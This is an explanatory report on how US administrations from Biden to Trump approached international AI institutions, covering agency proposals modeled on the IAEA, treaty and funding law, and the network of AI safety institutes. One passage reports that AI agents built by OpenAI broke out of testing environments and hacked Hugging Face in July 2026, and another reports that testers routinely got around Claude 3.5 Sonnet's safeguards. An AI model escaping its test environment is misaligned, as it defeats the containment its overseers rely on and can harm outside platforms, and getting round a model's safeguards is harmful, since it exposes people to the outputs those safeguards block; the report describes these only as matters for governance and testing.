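# United States government positions on global AI institutions, from Biden to Trump

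## What a global AI institution could do, and who decides the US position on one

Since 2023, governments, AI companies and researchers have proposed many designs for an international institution on artificial intelligence (AI). Some would mainly bring officials together once a year. Others would send inspectors into the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, much as inspectors now visit nuclear plants. The United States has unusual influence because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there and the United Nations charges it the highest dues of any country.

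The US position has changed with the president. Under Joe Biden, the government helped found a network of national AI testing offices and drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Under Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, it has denounced "global governance" of AI but has continued to deal with other governments on the subject, including China's.

A global AI institution, in the broad sense, is any standing international body, forum or network that deals with AI, whatever its powers. An international AI agency is an institution with its own staff and powers to set rules, inspect or license. A government can belong to several global AI institutions and still reject the idea of an international AI agency.

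### Five functions, from talk to inspection

The weakest thing an institution can do is give governments a place to exchange views. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting that the General Assembly created in 2025, does this without changing governments' rights or duties.

A second function is to assess the science. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review published research and summarize it for governments. The IPCC cannot order anyone to cut emissions, but its agreed findings make a government's inaction harder to defend. The nearest AI counterpart is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts whose term began in February 2026. The United States may reject even a body that only assesses science. In January 2026, Trump ordered the country to leave the IPCC and other bodies,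 according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026).

Developing tests and standards gives an institution more influence over countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and says one usually takes about two years to go from first proposal to adoption. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* explains that a country may depart from a standard, but Article 38 of the aviation convention requires it to notify the organization immediately of any difference between its own rules and the standard. Departing can be expensive, because other countries need not recognize certificates for aircraft and pilots that fall below the minimum. National regulators, not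 ICAO, certify aircraft.

To share incident reports, a state must hand over information that it may prefer to keep. Under World Health Organization (WHO) rules, a country has 24 hours to notify the organization once it judges that an outbreak may be an international emergency, even though the news may hurt its trade and tourism. (The United States left the WHO in January 2026.) An AI equivalent might cover events like one in July 2026, when, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In such a case, a private company would hold the facts first, and a government would have to get them from the company before it could share them. Much also depends on whether reporting is mandatory, since a voluntary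 channel may bind states less than a standard that they would lose too much by ignoring.

Inspection and licensing are at the top of the scale, and the usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its "safeguards" are checks that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. As the IAEA describes them, they start from the state's declaration of what it holds. Inspectors compare a plant's records with that declaration, verify the inventory, take environmental samples, and install seals and cameras to monitor the plant between visits. Routine inspections cover only certain points in a plant, but the agency can call for a special inspection if it finds the state's information inadequate.

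The weakness of such a system is that it can miss undeclared material. An extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, addresses this by opening the whole fuel cycle to inspectors, from uranium mines to waste sites, usually at 24 hours' notice and in some cases at two hours'. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 states had both the basic agreement and the protocol in force by the end of 2024. When a state breaks its agreement, the agency's Board of Governors can report it (US Department of Energy, 2021). Other states then decide whether to punish it, through the UN Security Council or on their own.

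The United States has always had easier terms than most countries. The IAEA inspects it and the other four recognized nuclear-weapon states under "voluntary offer" agreements, which cover civilian material and sites, according to the Arms Control Association. An AI inspectorate, by contrast, would presumably start in California, and Washington would be accepting for its own leading companies a degree of scrutiny that it has mostly helped apply to others. The IAEA also leaves the licensing of reactors to national regulators, so a body that could forbid the release of an AI model would have a power that neither of the two favored precedents has.

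### The 2023 calls for an agency

The comparison with the IAEA became popular in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, was one of its main promoters. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), an OpenAI post of 22 May by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future systems far beyond human-level AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a set threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Companies would first adopt some of these measures voluntarily, and individual countries would follow.

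Under the three executives' proposal, models below the threshold, including open-source ones, would need no licences or audits. The agency would focus on risks to human existence and leave each country to decide what an AI may say. Critics could fairly note that the proposal would not have covered OpenAI's products at the time.

Three weeks later the idea reached the UN. At a press briefing on 12 June, published as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, António Guterres said he would favor an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he praised for its expertise and for having some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that "only Member States can create it", which left the decision to governments, including that of the US. On 18 July the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*,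 Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some states for a new UN entity modeled on the IAEA, ICAO or the IPCC. The IAEA carries out inspections, ICAO writes standards and the IPCC reviews research, so a government could support a body like the IPCC while rejecting one like the IAEA.

Guterres also told the Council that AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can cross borders with very little trace. The last point bears directly on the IAEA analogy, since the agency's safeguards rely on counting a physical substance. OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use instead, which an inspector can at least measure.

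### Who speaks for the United States

Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*) requires American representatives at the UN to follow the President's instructions, including on every vote. Those instructions normally reach them through the Secretary of State. The same rule applies to US representatives to the IAEA. An ambassador who votes against an AI resolution is therefore carrying out a decision made in Washington.

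In practice, several offices take part in AI diplomacy. The State Department manages relations with international organizations, and the US Mission to the UN in New York negotiates texts and votes on them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios, shapes AI policy and often presents it abroad. The Commerce Department houses the government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and controls exports of advanced chips. The Treasury is involved because its secretary, Scott Bessent, has led economic talks with Beijing. When the Security Council discussed the risks of frontier AI on 23 September 2026, Kratsios gave the American position. He warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports.

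A speech like that gives other governments an idea of what to expect, but it creates no obligation, and the next official can take a different position. A vote in the General Assembly is firmer because it records the country's position on a particular text, though Assembly resolutions on a subject like AI are still recommendations. The United States can also join a consensus and issue an explanation of position, a statement of how it interprets the text or which parts it does not accept.

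The United States has a veto in the Security Council but not in the General Assembly, where a majority can create a panel or a forum even if Washington votes no. Washington can then stay away or try to deny the new body funding, but it cannot stop other countries from meeting.

### Treaties, executive agreements and declarations

How much a signature commits the United States depends on the kind of document. In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that the President may ratify only after two thirds of the Senate has approved it. That approval is hard to get because neither party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s. Treaties have made up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era, according to *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office.

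Most of the rest are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law as treaties do, but without the Senate vote a treaty needs. The President's authority to make one can come from an act of Congress, an earlier treaty, or the Constitution alone. The State Department weighs eight factors in choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement, only one of which is the preference of Congress. The courts have not settled whether some subjects require a treaty.

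One provision of the U.S. Code suggests that a president could not take the country into a new AI agency without Congress. It lets the Secretary of State arrange participation in international activities as they arise, but it does not authorize joining an international organization, or taking part in one for more than a year, without congressional approval. Yet according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department cited only the President's constitutional powers for the agreement that established the Board of Peace, an international body that Trump launched in 2026. The provision restricts only the authority it grants, so a president who claims a separate power under the Constitution can argue that it does not apply. That argument might be enough for a forum with a small secretariat, but an agency with the right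 to enter American companies would almost certainly need Congress to pass a new domestic law.

The declarations that governments issue at AI summits belong to a third category, non-binding instruments. Presidents claim the right to make these political commitments without asking Congress, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on that claim. A later administration can drop one without legal penalty. The Congressional Research Service points out that these commitments can still matter, because they create moral and political pressure to comply and sometimes serve as drafts for binding agreements.

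Since 2023, the Case-Zablocki Act, the law on reporting international agreements, has also required the Secretary of State to send Congress each month the non-binding texts likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. The published reports include a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI. However, a large exemption covers instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, where some AI cooperation is likely to fall. Congress can go further by passing "report-and-wait" laws, which the Congressional Research Service (2023) describes as requiring a president to submit an agreement and wait while lawmakers decide whether to block it. The law of this type that Congress used for the Iran nuclear deal applied whether or not the deal was binding.

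The United States can leave an international institution more easily than it can join one. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered agencies by memorandum to stop taking part in and funding 66 international organizations, 31 of them UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). One of the 66 was the UN's framework convention on climate change, a treaty the Senate had approved in 1992.

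### Congress and the money

International bodies are funded by assessed contributions, which members are legally obliged to pay, and voluntary contributions. Schaefer (2026) told a House committee that the UN charges the United States 22 percent of its regular budget and just over 26 percent of its peacekeeping budget, about $2.2 billion in total for 2026. Schaefer compared this with the countries that pay less than $40,000 and have an equal vote in the General Assembly, a comparison that critics of the UN in Congress often find persuasive.

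Only Congress can appropriate the American share of an international organization's funding. It has usually appropriated lump sums for whole categories of organizations, leaving the executive branch to decide how to divide the money, often with little consultation. Congress can also set conditions on the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026), the 2026 spending law withholds 10 percent of the funds for certain UN entities until the Secretary of State reports progress on matters such as audits and whistleblower protection. In the late 1990s, Congress tied the payment of overdue bills to UN reforms and secured a cut in the American share of the UN's regular budget.

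Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $263.8 million in dues to international organizations, 83 percent less than the year before, and nothing for the UN's regular budget. But the administration singled out some organizations as making "America safer and more secure", including the IAEA and ICAO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025). So whatever its objection to a new agency, the administration was willing to fund some international bodies that inspect or set standards, including two that people cite as models for AI.

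The United States can withhold its UN dues, but the unpaid amounts remain as debt, and a member whose debts reach the equivalent of two years' dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. By 30 September 2026 the United States owed $1.31 billion to the UN's regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). If the regular budget funded a future AI body, the United States would be billed for its share even if it had voted against the body, whereas it could ignore a body funded by voluntary contributions without owing anything.

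### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI proposes an agency on the model of the IAEA |
| 18 July 2023 | UN Security Council holds its first debate on AI |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | First AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain |
| 21 March 2024 | General Assembly adopts a US-drafted resolution on AI |
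| 14 May 2024 | US and Chinese officials discuss AI risk in Geneva |
| September 2024 | UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| November 2024 | International network of AI safety institutes launches in San Francisco |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order |
| 11 February 2025 | United States declines to sign the Paris AI summit declaration |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
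| August 2025 | General Assembly creates the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue |
| December 2025 | United States launches Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains |
| 7 January 2026 | Trump orders withdrawal from 66 international organizations |
| February 2026 | UN scientific panel begins its term; AI summit in New Delhi |
| July 2026 | Global Dialogue meets in Geneva |
| September 2026 | G20 ministers agree the Carolina Principles on emerging technology |
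| 23 September 2026 | Security Council meets on frontier AI risk |
| September 2026 | United States and China reach a narrow deal on AI incidents |
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 leaders due to meet in Miami |

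## How the Biden administration answered calls for an international AI agency

The Biden administration seems never to have explicitly endorsed or rejected the international AI agency, or "IAEA for AI," that OpenAI and António Guterres proposed in mid-2023. But the officials who spoke most about AI abroad, including Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, made general remarks about new institutions and signed documents that suggest they did not want one. They preferred voluntary rules that they could write quickly with allies, mostly in existing organizations.

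### What officials said about an agency

Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, made one of the earliest relevant remarks. In a June 2023 interview, he said of AI, "If this is 1945, we don't have until 1957" (The Record, *State Dept cyber ambassador calls for new AI regulations*). Fick did not explain the second date, but the IAEA began in 1957, as Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence*. If he had the agency in mind, his point was that AI governance had to come faster. He thought the United States had less than a year to put some form of governance in place for generative AI, and few international agencies have started work that fast.

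On 19 July 2023, the day after Guterres spoke to the Security Council, a moderator at the Aspen Security Forum told a panel that Guterres wanted the UN to be the forum for a global body, and asked how to build an international framework. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, replied that action would come in waves and turned to privacy legislation, according to the forum's transcript, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She did not mention the UN. Earlier in the session, when asked about a single AI agency inside the US government, she had said "it's not a workable model", reasoning that AI has too many applications for any one measure to deal with. The same reasoning could count against a single world agency, though she did not extend it that far.

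In an op-ed the following week, *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, Blinken and Raimondo listed the channels they meant to use: the G7 group of rich democracies, a US-EU trade and technology council, the coming British summit on AI safety, and the Global Partnership on AI, a forum in which India was to play a leading part. They mentioned discussions with the UN as a way to include more countries, but said nothing about an agency.

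Fick came closest to rejecting an international AI agency on 15 November 2023, at a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked whether the State Department would work through existing institutions, call special conventions or make bilateral agreements. Fick said the country could form a new alliance of perhaps 12 to 18 "techno democracies", an idea think tanks had been discussing, or adapt its existing alliances and partnerships. He said that he, the department and Blinken all favored the second option, and that the government should not set up new secretariats with overhead, "creating new sets of meetings for people to attend". His answer concerned a club of democracies rather than the IAEA model, but his objection to the overhead of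 a small secretariat suggests he would be unlikely to welcome a corps of inspectors.

The senators also asked about inspection. Robert Menendez asked how anyone would enforce a pledge by the United States and China to limit AI in nuclear weapons systems. Fick called the question "exactly the right one" and referred it to colleagues elsewhere in the department. James Risch, the committee's senior Republican, doubted that countries that misbehave in public would behave in a locked laboratory. Fick largely agreed, saying that controlling access to this kind of software was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible." He reasoned that North Korea had built nuclear weapons despite poverty, isolation and sanctions, and that developing advanced software would be much easier.

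That is a serious objection to the nuclear comparison, though OpenAI's suggestion to track computing power would have addressed part of it. Fick told the committee that export controls on advanced chips were one of his main tools against rivals, and those controls make sense only if a government can track hardware to some degree. An inspectorate could in principle have relied on tracking hardware too.

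In February 2024, Seth Center, the State Department's deputy envoy for critical and emerging technology, said AI safety "truly needs to be a global conversation" and that it should include China (Nextgov, *US has shared AI security interests with ‘every country around the world’*, 2024). He also expected countries to end up with different laws and regulations. On that view, each government would keep the power to make its own rules.

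### What the administration built instead

Blinken favored coalitions before ChatGPT was released. In July 2021 he was planning networks of technology partnerships with other democracies, according to *Secretary of State Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy* (Peterson, 2021). From 2023 the administration applied the same approach to AI through statements, orders and agreements, none of which gave an international body the power to inspect a company or license a model.

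| Document or event | Main function | Who would carry it out | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statement to the Security Council, July 2023 | Exchange views | Governments | No |
| Executive Order 14110, international section, October 2023 | Develop standards | US agencies, with allies and existing standards bodies | On US agencies only |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Develop standards; share incident reports | AI companies | No |
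| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Develop standards; exchange views | Endorsing governments | No |
| State Department digital strategy, May 2024 | Exchange views; develop standards | US diplomats, in existing organizations | No |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Set legal standards; exchange views | Governments that join | Yes, after ratification |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Develop tests | US AI Safety Institute | On US agencies only |
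| Blinken's Security Council meeting, December 2024 | Exchange views | Security Council members | No |

Deputy UN ambassador Jeffrey DeLaurentis spoke for the United States at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023. Guterres had just backed a new UN body, and China's ambassador supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting principles. DeLaurentis agreed that countries should work together on AI, but he focused on human rights. "No member states should use AI to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people," he said, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The remark set a standard for governments, with China an obvious target, but it included no proposal for an institution to uphold that standard.

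Three days later, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on the safety and security of their models and on helping people recognize AI-generated content. The administration based much of its diplomacy on these commitments. Fick told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the plan was for businesses around the world to adopt the commitments and for governments to then build their own codes and frameworks on them.

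The administration worked first through the G7, which had begun the Hiroshima process, a series of talks on generative AI, under Japan's presidency. On 30 October 2023 the G7 published a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. Fick said in written answers to senators that its 11 principles were "directly inspired by" the American commitments. The code recommends that developers test their systems for safety risks, research possible harms and publicly report their systems' limitations. It is also one of the few Biden-era texts to address incident sharing, which it encourages developers to do with one another and with governments. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the code. In February 2025, after Biden had left office, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, began collecting voluntary reports from companies on how they applied it.

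Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the day the G7 published its code of conduct. Section 11, on international work, instructed the State Department to expand its work with allies and partners and to encourage other countries to support commitments like those of the American companies. It put the Commerce Department in charge of promoting common technical standards abroad through existing standards bodies. The section also covered AI in poorer countries and the protection of critical infrastructure across borders.

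The most demanding provision of Biden's executive order on AI required companies training the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their plans and the results of their safety tests. An international inspectorate would need much the same information, but under the order it went only to the US government. Because the requirement rested on an executive order, a later president could revoke it alone, and Trump did so on the first day of his second term.

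For military AI, the administration used a political declaration it had launched in The Hague in February 2023. By the end of 2024, nearly 60 governments had endorsed it, but not China or Russia. The endorsing governments committed to having senior officials oversee the development and use of military AI, including in weapons, and to using it in line with the laws of war. They have no way to check on one another's compliance. Fick described the declaration to senators as a way to make good behavior the global norm, and said he was "under no illusion" that adversaries would always comply.

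The State Department's digital strategy, published in May 2024, called this approach "digital solidarity". It meant working with other countries toward shared goals, helping them build their own capacity, and supporting one another. Fick had already used the phrase at the 2023 hearing, where he contrasted it with "digital sovereignty", the idea, popular in Europe, that a country should control its own technology. He wanted allies to coordinate research spending and make their regulations compatible, so that companies could sell into one large market. The strategy covered AI alongside undersea cables, cloud computing and cybersecurity, and proposed working on all of them through existing organizations.

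The only treaty among these documents was the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States signed on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. Countries that join the convention must ensure that their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The rules for private companies are looser, since each government may either apply the convention's obligations to them directly or deal with the risks by other means. The convention does not apply to national defense. Governments that ratify it will meet regularly to discuss how it is working, but each country supervises itself through a national body.

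The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe. Biden left office without ratifying it, so the American signature did not oblige the United States to carry out the convention's terms. Ratification would have given the United States duties about the use of AI, but few about building frontier models, which OpenAI's proposed agency would have overseen. Canada and Japan signed the convention in February 2025.

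Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 was mostly about the government's own use of AI. It made the US AI Safety Institute "a key hub" of the government's AI safety work, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, which housed the institute. American testing expertise would therefore be based in a national office, which could cooperate with similar offices abroad through the International Network that the United States launched the next month. The memorandum also directed the State Department to write a strategy for international AI governance that would cover allies, partners and competitors, according to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. The department had 120 days, which put the deadline in late February 2025, a month into Trump's term.

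### Blinken at the Security Council, December 2024

On 19 December 2024, with a month left in office, Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. According to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he presented most of these efforts as parts of one project. He listed the company commitments, the G7 code, the network of safety institutes, the Council of Europe treaty and the military declaration. He also mentioned the General Assembly resolution that the United States had drafted that year, and a statement by Biden and Xi Jinping in November that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

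Blinken said the UN Security Council would have to use its collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". This is probably the closest a senior Biden official came to the idea of an international AI agency. But he gave the task to a body where the United States has a veto, so although the Council can impose obligations on every UN member, Washington could have blocked any that fell on American companies.

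China and Russia also have vetoes, and both disliked the direction of American policy, which made any eventual agreement uncertain. Digital Watch's summary of the debate, *9821st meeting* (2024), reports that Russia objected to the Council taking up AI as a separate subject and accused Western countries of trying to dominate AI governance. China opposed rules drawn up by a small number of countries.

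Guterres's requests had become more modest by then. He reminded the Council that in 2023 he had welcomed calls for a UN entity with powers to monitor and govern AI. Now he urged governments to quickly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue, both promised in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. He also asked for binding rules on autonomous weapons by 2026, but did not press for an inspectorate. The administration had joined the consensus on the Compact, so Washington and the UN leadership were closer at the end of Biden's term than in July 2023.

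### Why many small arrangements

Fick gave the senators their fullest explanation of the policy, starting with speed. He said voluntary commitments could be ready in weeks and would not hold back innovation, which he saw as the country's main advantage over its rivals. He called them a first step and left room for firmer rules later. The EU had drafted its AI Act, a binding law, before the release of ChatGPT, and Fick said events had to some extent overtaken it before it passed. He was not a neutral critic, since the administration was lobbying European governments over the law at the time. But a treaty among nearly 200 countries would presumably take longer to write than an EU law and be harder to amend.

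A second reason, according to Fick, was that most AI talent works for private companies, and international rules could succeed only if companies and civil society helped to make them. Companies took part in the G7 consultations, and many attended the Bletchley summit. An intergovernmental agency would have had to recruit experts from the firms it oversaw, at public-sector salaries, while national institutes were already hiring from the same small pool. A weakness of this approach is that companies had a large part in writing the standards that were supposed to restrain them. The G7 code closely follows promises that American firms had already been willing to make.

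The administration also wanted to draft the rules with countries that shared its politics. Blinken said democracies had to stay ahead in developing AI to "lead the world in setting the norms" for its use, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Fick described a process that would start with the United States, the EU, Japan, Australia and South Korea, then bring in as many "middle ground states" as would accept rights-respecting uses of AI. Rivals could then follow the norms or visibly decline to, and Washington would have more authority to criticize those that declined.

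In written answers to the committee, the State Department said it was working with like-minded countries in two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, to slow the spread of technologies that authoritarian governments misuse. Such statements show that officials saw themselves as competing with authoritarian governments in parts of the UN, though none in these exchanges said outright that the UN was the wrong place for an AI agency because China and Russia vote there. An AI agency with universal membership would have given authoritarian governments a say over its staff, its budget and possibly its access to American laboratories.

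The Biden administration was still willing to deal with China. Britain, as host, invited China to the Bletchley summit, and the State Department defended the resulting declaration, arguing that China's endorsement of a text that mentioned human rights and transparency helped bring international norms closer to American interests. The administration seems to have wanted China to agree on shared risks without giving it an equal part in drafting the rules. American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk.

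Relying on many arrangements caused practical problems. Senator Young complained that the number of forums made American policy "complicated and confusing" to follow. Fick replied that four efforts had come together in ten days (the G7 code, Biden's order, the Bletchley declaration and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act) and that the next step was to merge them into a common framework. He could not yet say who would take part. Friendly countries also disagreed at times, as the quarrel over the AI Act showed.

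### The countries left outside

Most countries had no part in writing these rules. The G7 has seven members, and the Council of Europe convention had 11 signatories when Blinken spoke, counting the EU as one. Nine nations and the European Commission attended the first meeting of the International Network, according to TIME. Fewer than a third of the UN's 193 members supported even the military declaration, the broadest of the four.

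Representatives of developing countries objected to this at the December 2024 meeting. Algeria, Sierra Leone and Guyana called for mechanisms that would let developing countries help design AI security on equal terms, according to Digital Watch. Ecuador's foreign minister praised the planned global dialogue and said poorer countries must not let others put up barriers to their use of AI. Mozambique asked for legally binding standards on AI in armed conflict. The complaint is practical as well as moral, because a country that did not help write a code has less reason to follow it and may turn to China for technology and a different set of rules.

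The State Department was aware of that danger and told the Senate committee that Beijing wins support by promising developing countries access to AI, even when the details are "nebulous". As part of the department's own offer, Blinken had promised to work with Congress on $15 million to help governments use AI for the UN's development goals. The department also expected to spend at least $7.5 million over five years on programs to promote responsible AI, including one that helps low- and middle-income countries take part in international discussions. These sums are small when divided among more than a hundred such countries.

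The second part of the administration's answer was to work through the UN. The General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI had more than 100 co-sponsors and passed by consensus. Vice President Kamala Harris said that "all nations must be guided by a common set of understandings" on AI (Harris, 2024, *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*). The administration also supported a Chinese-drafted resolution on access to AI, and it set up a group at the UN with Morocco where experts from any member state could compare how they were adopting the technology.

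The charge that the Biden administration ignored most of the world was partly fair. Bodies open to every country could discuss AI, agree on broad principles and share advice on using it, but small groups of mostly wealthy countries tested frontier models and wrote detailed standards for their developers. One reason was that few governments had the staff to test a frontier model in 2024. Still, countries outside those groups had to rely on others' test results and had no right to request a test.

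## The network of AI safety institutes and what became of it

By early 2024 a few governments had created AI safety institutes to test frontier models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the European Union soon followed. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, such institutes research AI safety, work with companies to test models before release, and write guidance.

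The main institution the Biden administration created in this field was a network of AI safety institutes. The United States still belongs to the network, though both the network and the American institute have dropped "safety" from their names.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU attached a Statement of Intent to the leaders' declaration, expressing a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists steps that governments "may" take: sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, exchanging or jointly creating tests, and setting up shared technical resources. Monitoring incidents went beyond testing and could have grown into a reporting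 system like the one the World Health Organization runs for outbreaks. But the governments promised none of these steps, and CSIS noted that they had defined no specific goals or mechanisms.

The United States already had similar arrangements with individual partners. In April 2024 it had signed a memorandum with Britain on cooperation between the two countries' AI safety institutes and opened a dialogue with the EU's AI Office on tools for evaluating models. A network would let more governments divide up the research and save on scarce staff. CSIS also saw an American interest in the network, because common safety practices would mostly affect American companies. The EU's AI Office had until May 2025 to draw up codes of practice for frontier developers, almost all of them American, and it might draw on the network's work. By joining the same network, the United States could hope to influence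 the EU's rules, which Congress had no say in.

Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but were not among the network's ten founding members. Those were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not signed the statement, and it is still the only African member.

The Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidency. The United States became the first chair. The members agreed on four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing models, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and sharing information to include more countries. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, the official fact sheet, expressed the hope that the network would "avoid a patchwork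 of global governance that could hamper innovation". The Biden administration was therefore already presenting the network as good for American companies.

The network set out to build a common science for testing frontier AI, but China, which had endorsed the Bletchley declaration a year earlier, was not a member. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), Gina Raimondo had described the project as coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners". In a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road", according to TIME. The main competitors to American models were emerging in China. On the day the meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model thought to be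 the first to rival o1, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering.

The members also announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, audio and text that people can use for fraud, impersonation or sexual abuse. Based on the figures in the fact sheet, this total appears to include only one year of South Korea's four-year pledge of $7.2 million. Australia promised about $1.4 million a year. Another $4.25 million came from two American foundations and the AI Safety Fund, a joint project of leading AI developers and philanthropies. The American government planned to provide its $3.8 million through USAID, the foreign aid agency, for AI projects in partner countries, including some research on synthetic content. The Trump administration closed USAID the next year.

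### What the network could not do

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations", and the network was to be a forum for their experts. It could not set rules, inspect companies, compel them to hand over models or stop a release, although Raimondo, who had announced the network in Seoul, told the San Francisco meeting that "we can't release models that are going to endanger people". Mandatory tests of advanced systems would have required national laws. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, supported making such tests mandatory at the same event, TIME reported.

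The two leading institutes depended on companies' consent even at home. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American one, said all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the British institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on companies' goodwill.

Testing by consent could still produce useful results. In the week of the network's launch, the American and British institutes published preliminary findings from a pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found that users could "routinely" get around the safeguards meant to stop the model from answering harmful requests. But the test involved only two governments and one company, and the network's other eight members had no right to repeat it.

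The United States also kept its most sensitive testing domestic. At the San Francisco meeting, it announced a task force, chaired by the US AI Safety Institute, to test models for risks in areas such as nuclear security, biological weapons and cyberattacks. All the participants were American, including the Defense and Energy Departments and the National Security Agency.

### The first joint test

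In October and November 2024, before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released openly, so they needed no special access from the company. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K consists of grade school math problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether a model will make up an answer. MMMLU covers general knowledge in 14 languages.

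The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the first two benchmarks were probably too easy for current models. The institutes mainly wanted to see whether they would get the same results when testing the same model.

The American, British and Singaporean teams at first got different scores when they tested the model on math problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples. But the model scored 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 in the British and 89.9 in the Singaporean. The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software extracted the final answer from the text. After the corrections,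 Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

The reading test produced a wider gap, for a different reason. The American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3, on a measure that combines how much of the correct answer a response includes with how much of the response is correct. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the others used basic ones. All of these scores are valid, but they measure different things, and which one matters depends on the purpose of the test. For a dangerous skill, such as helping with a cyberattack, the higher score is probably the better guide, because a determined attacker would also put effort into the instructions.

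Only the American institute ran the language benchmark. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the institute had written all the worked examples in English, which may have widened the gap. Other members suggested that native speakers help with future tests.

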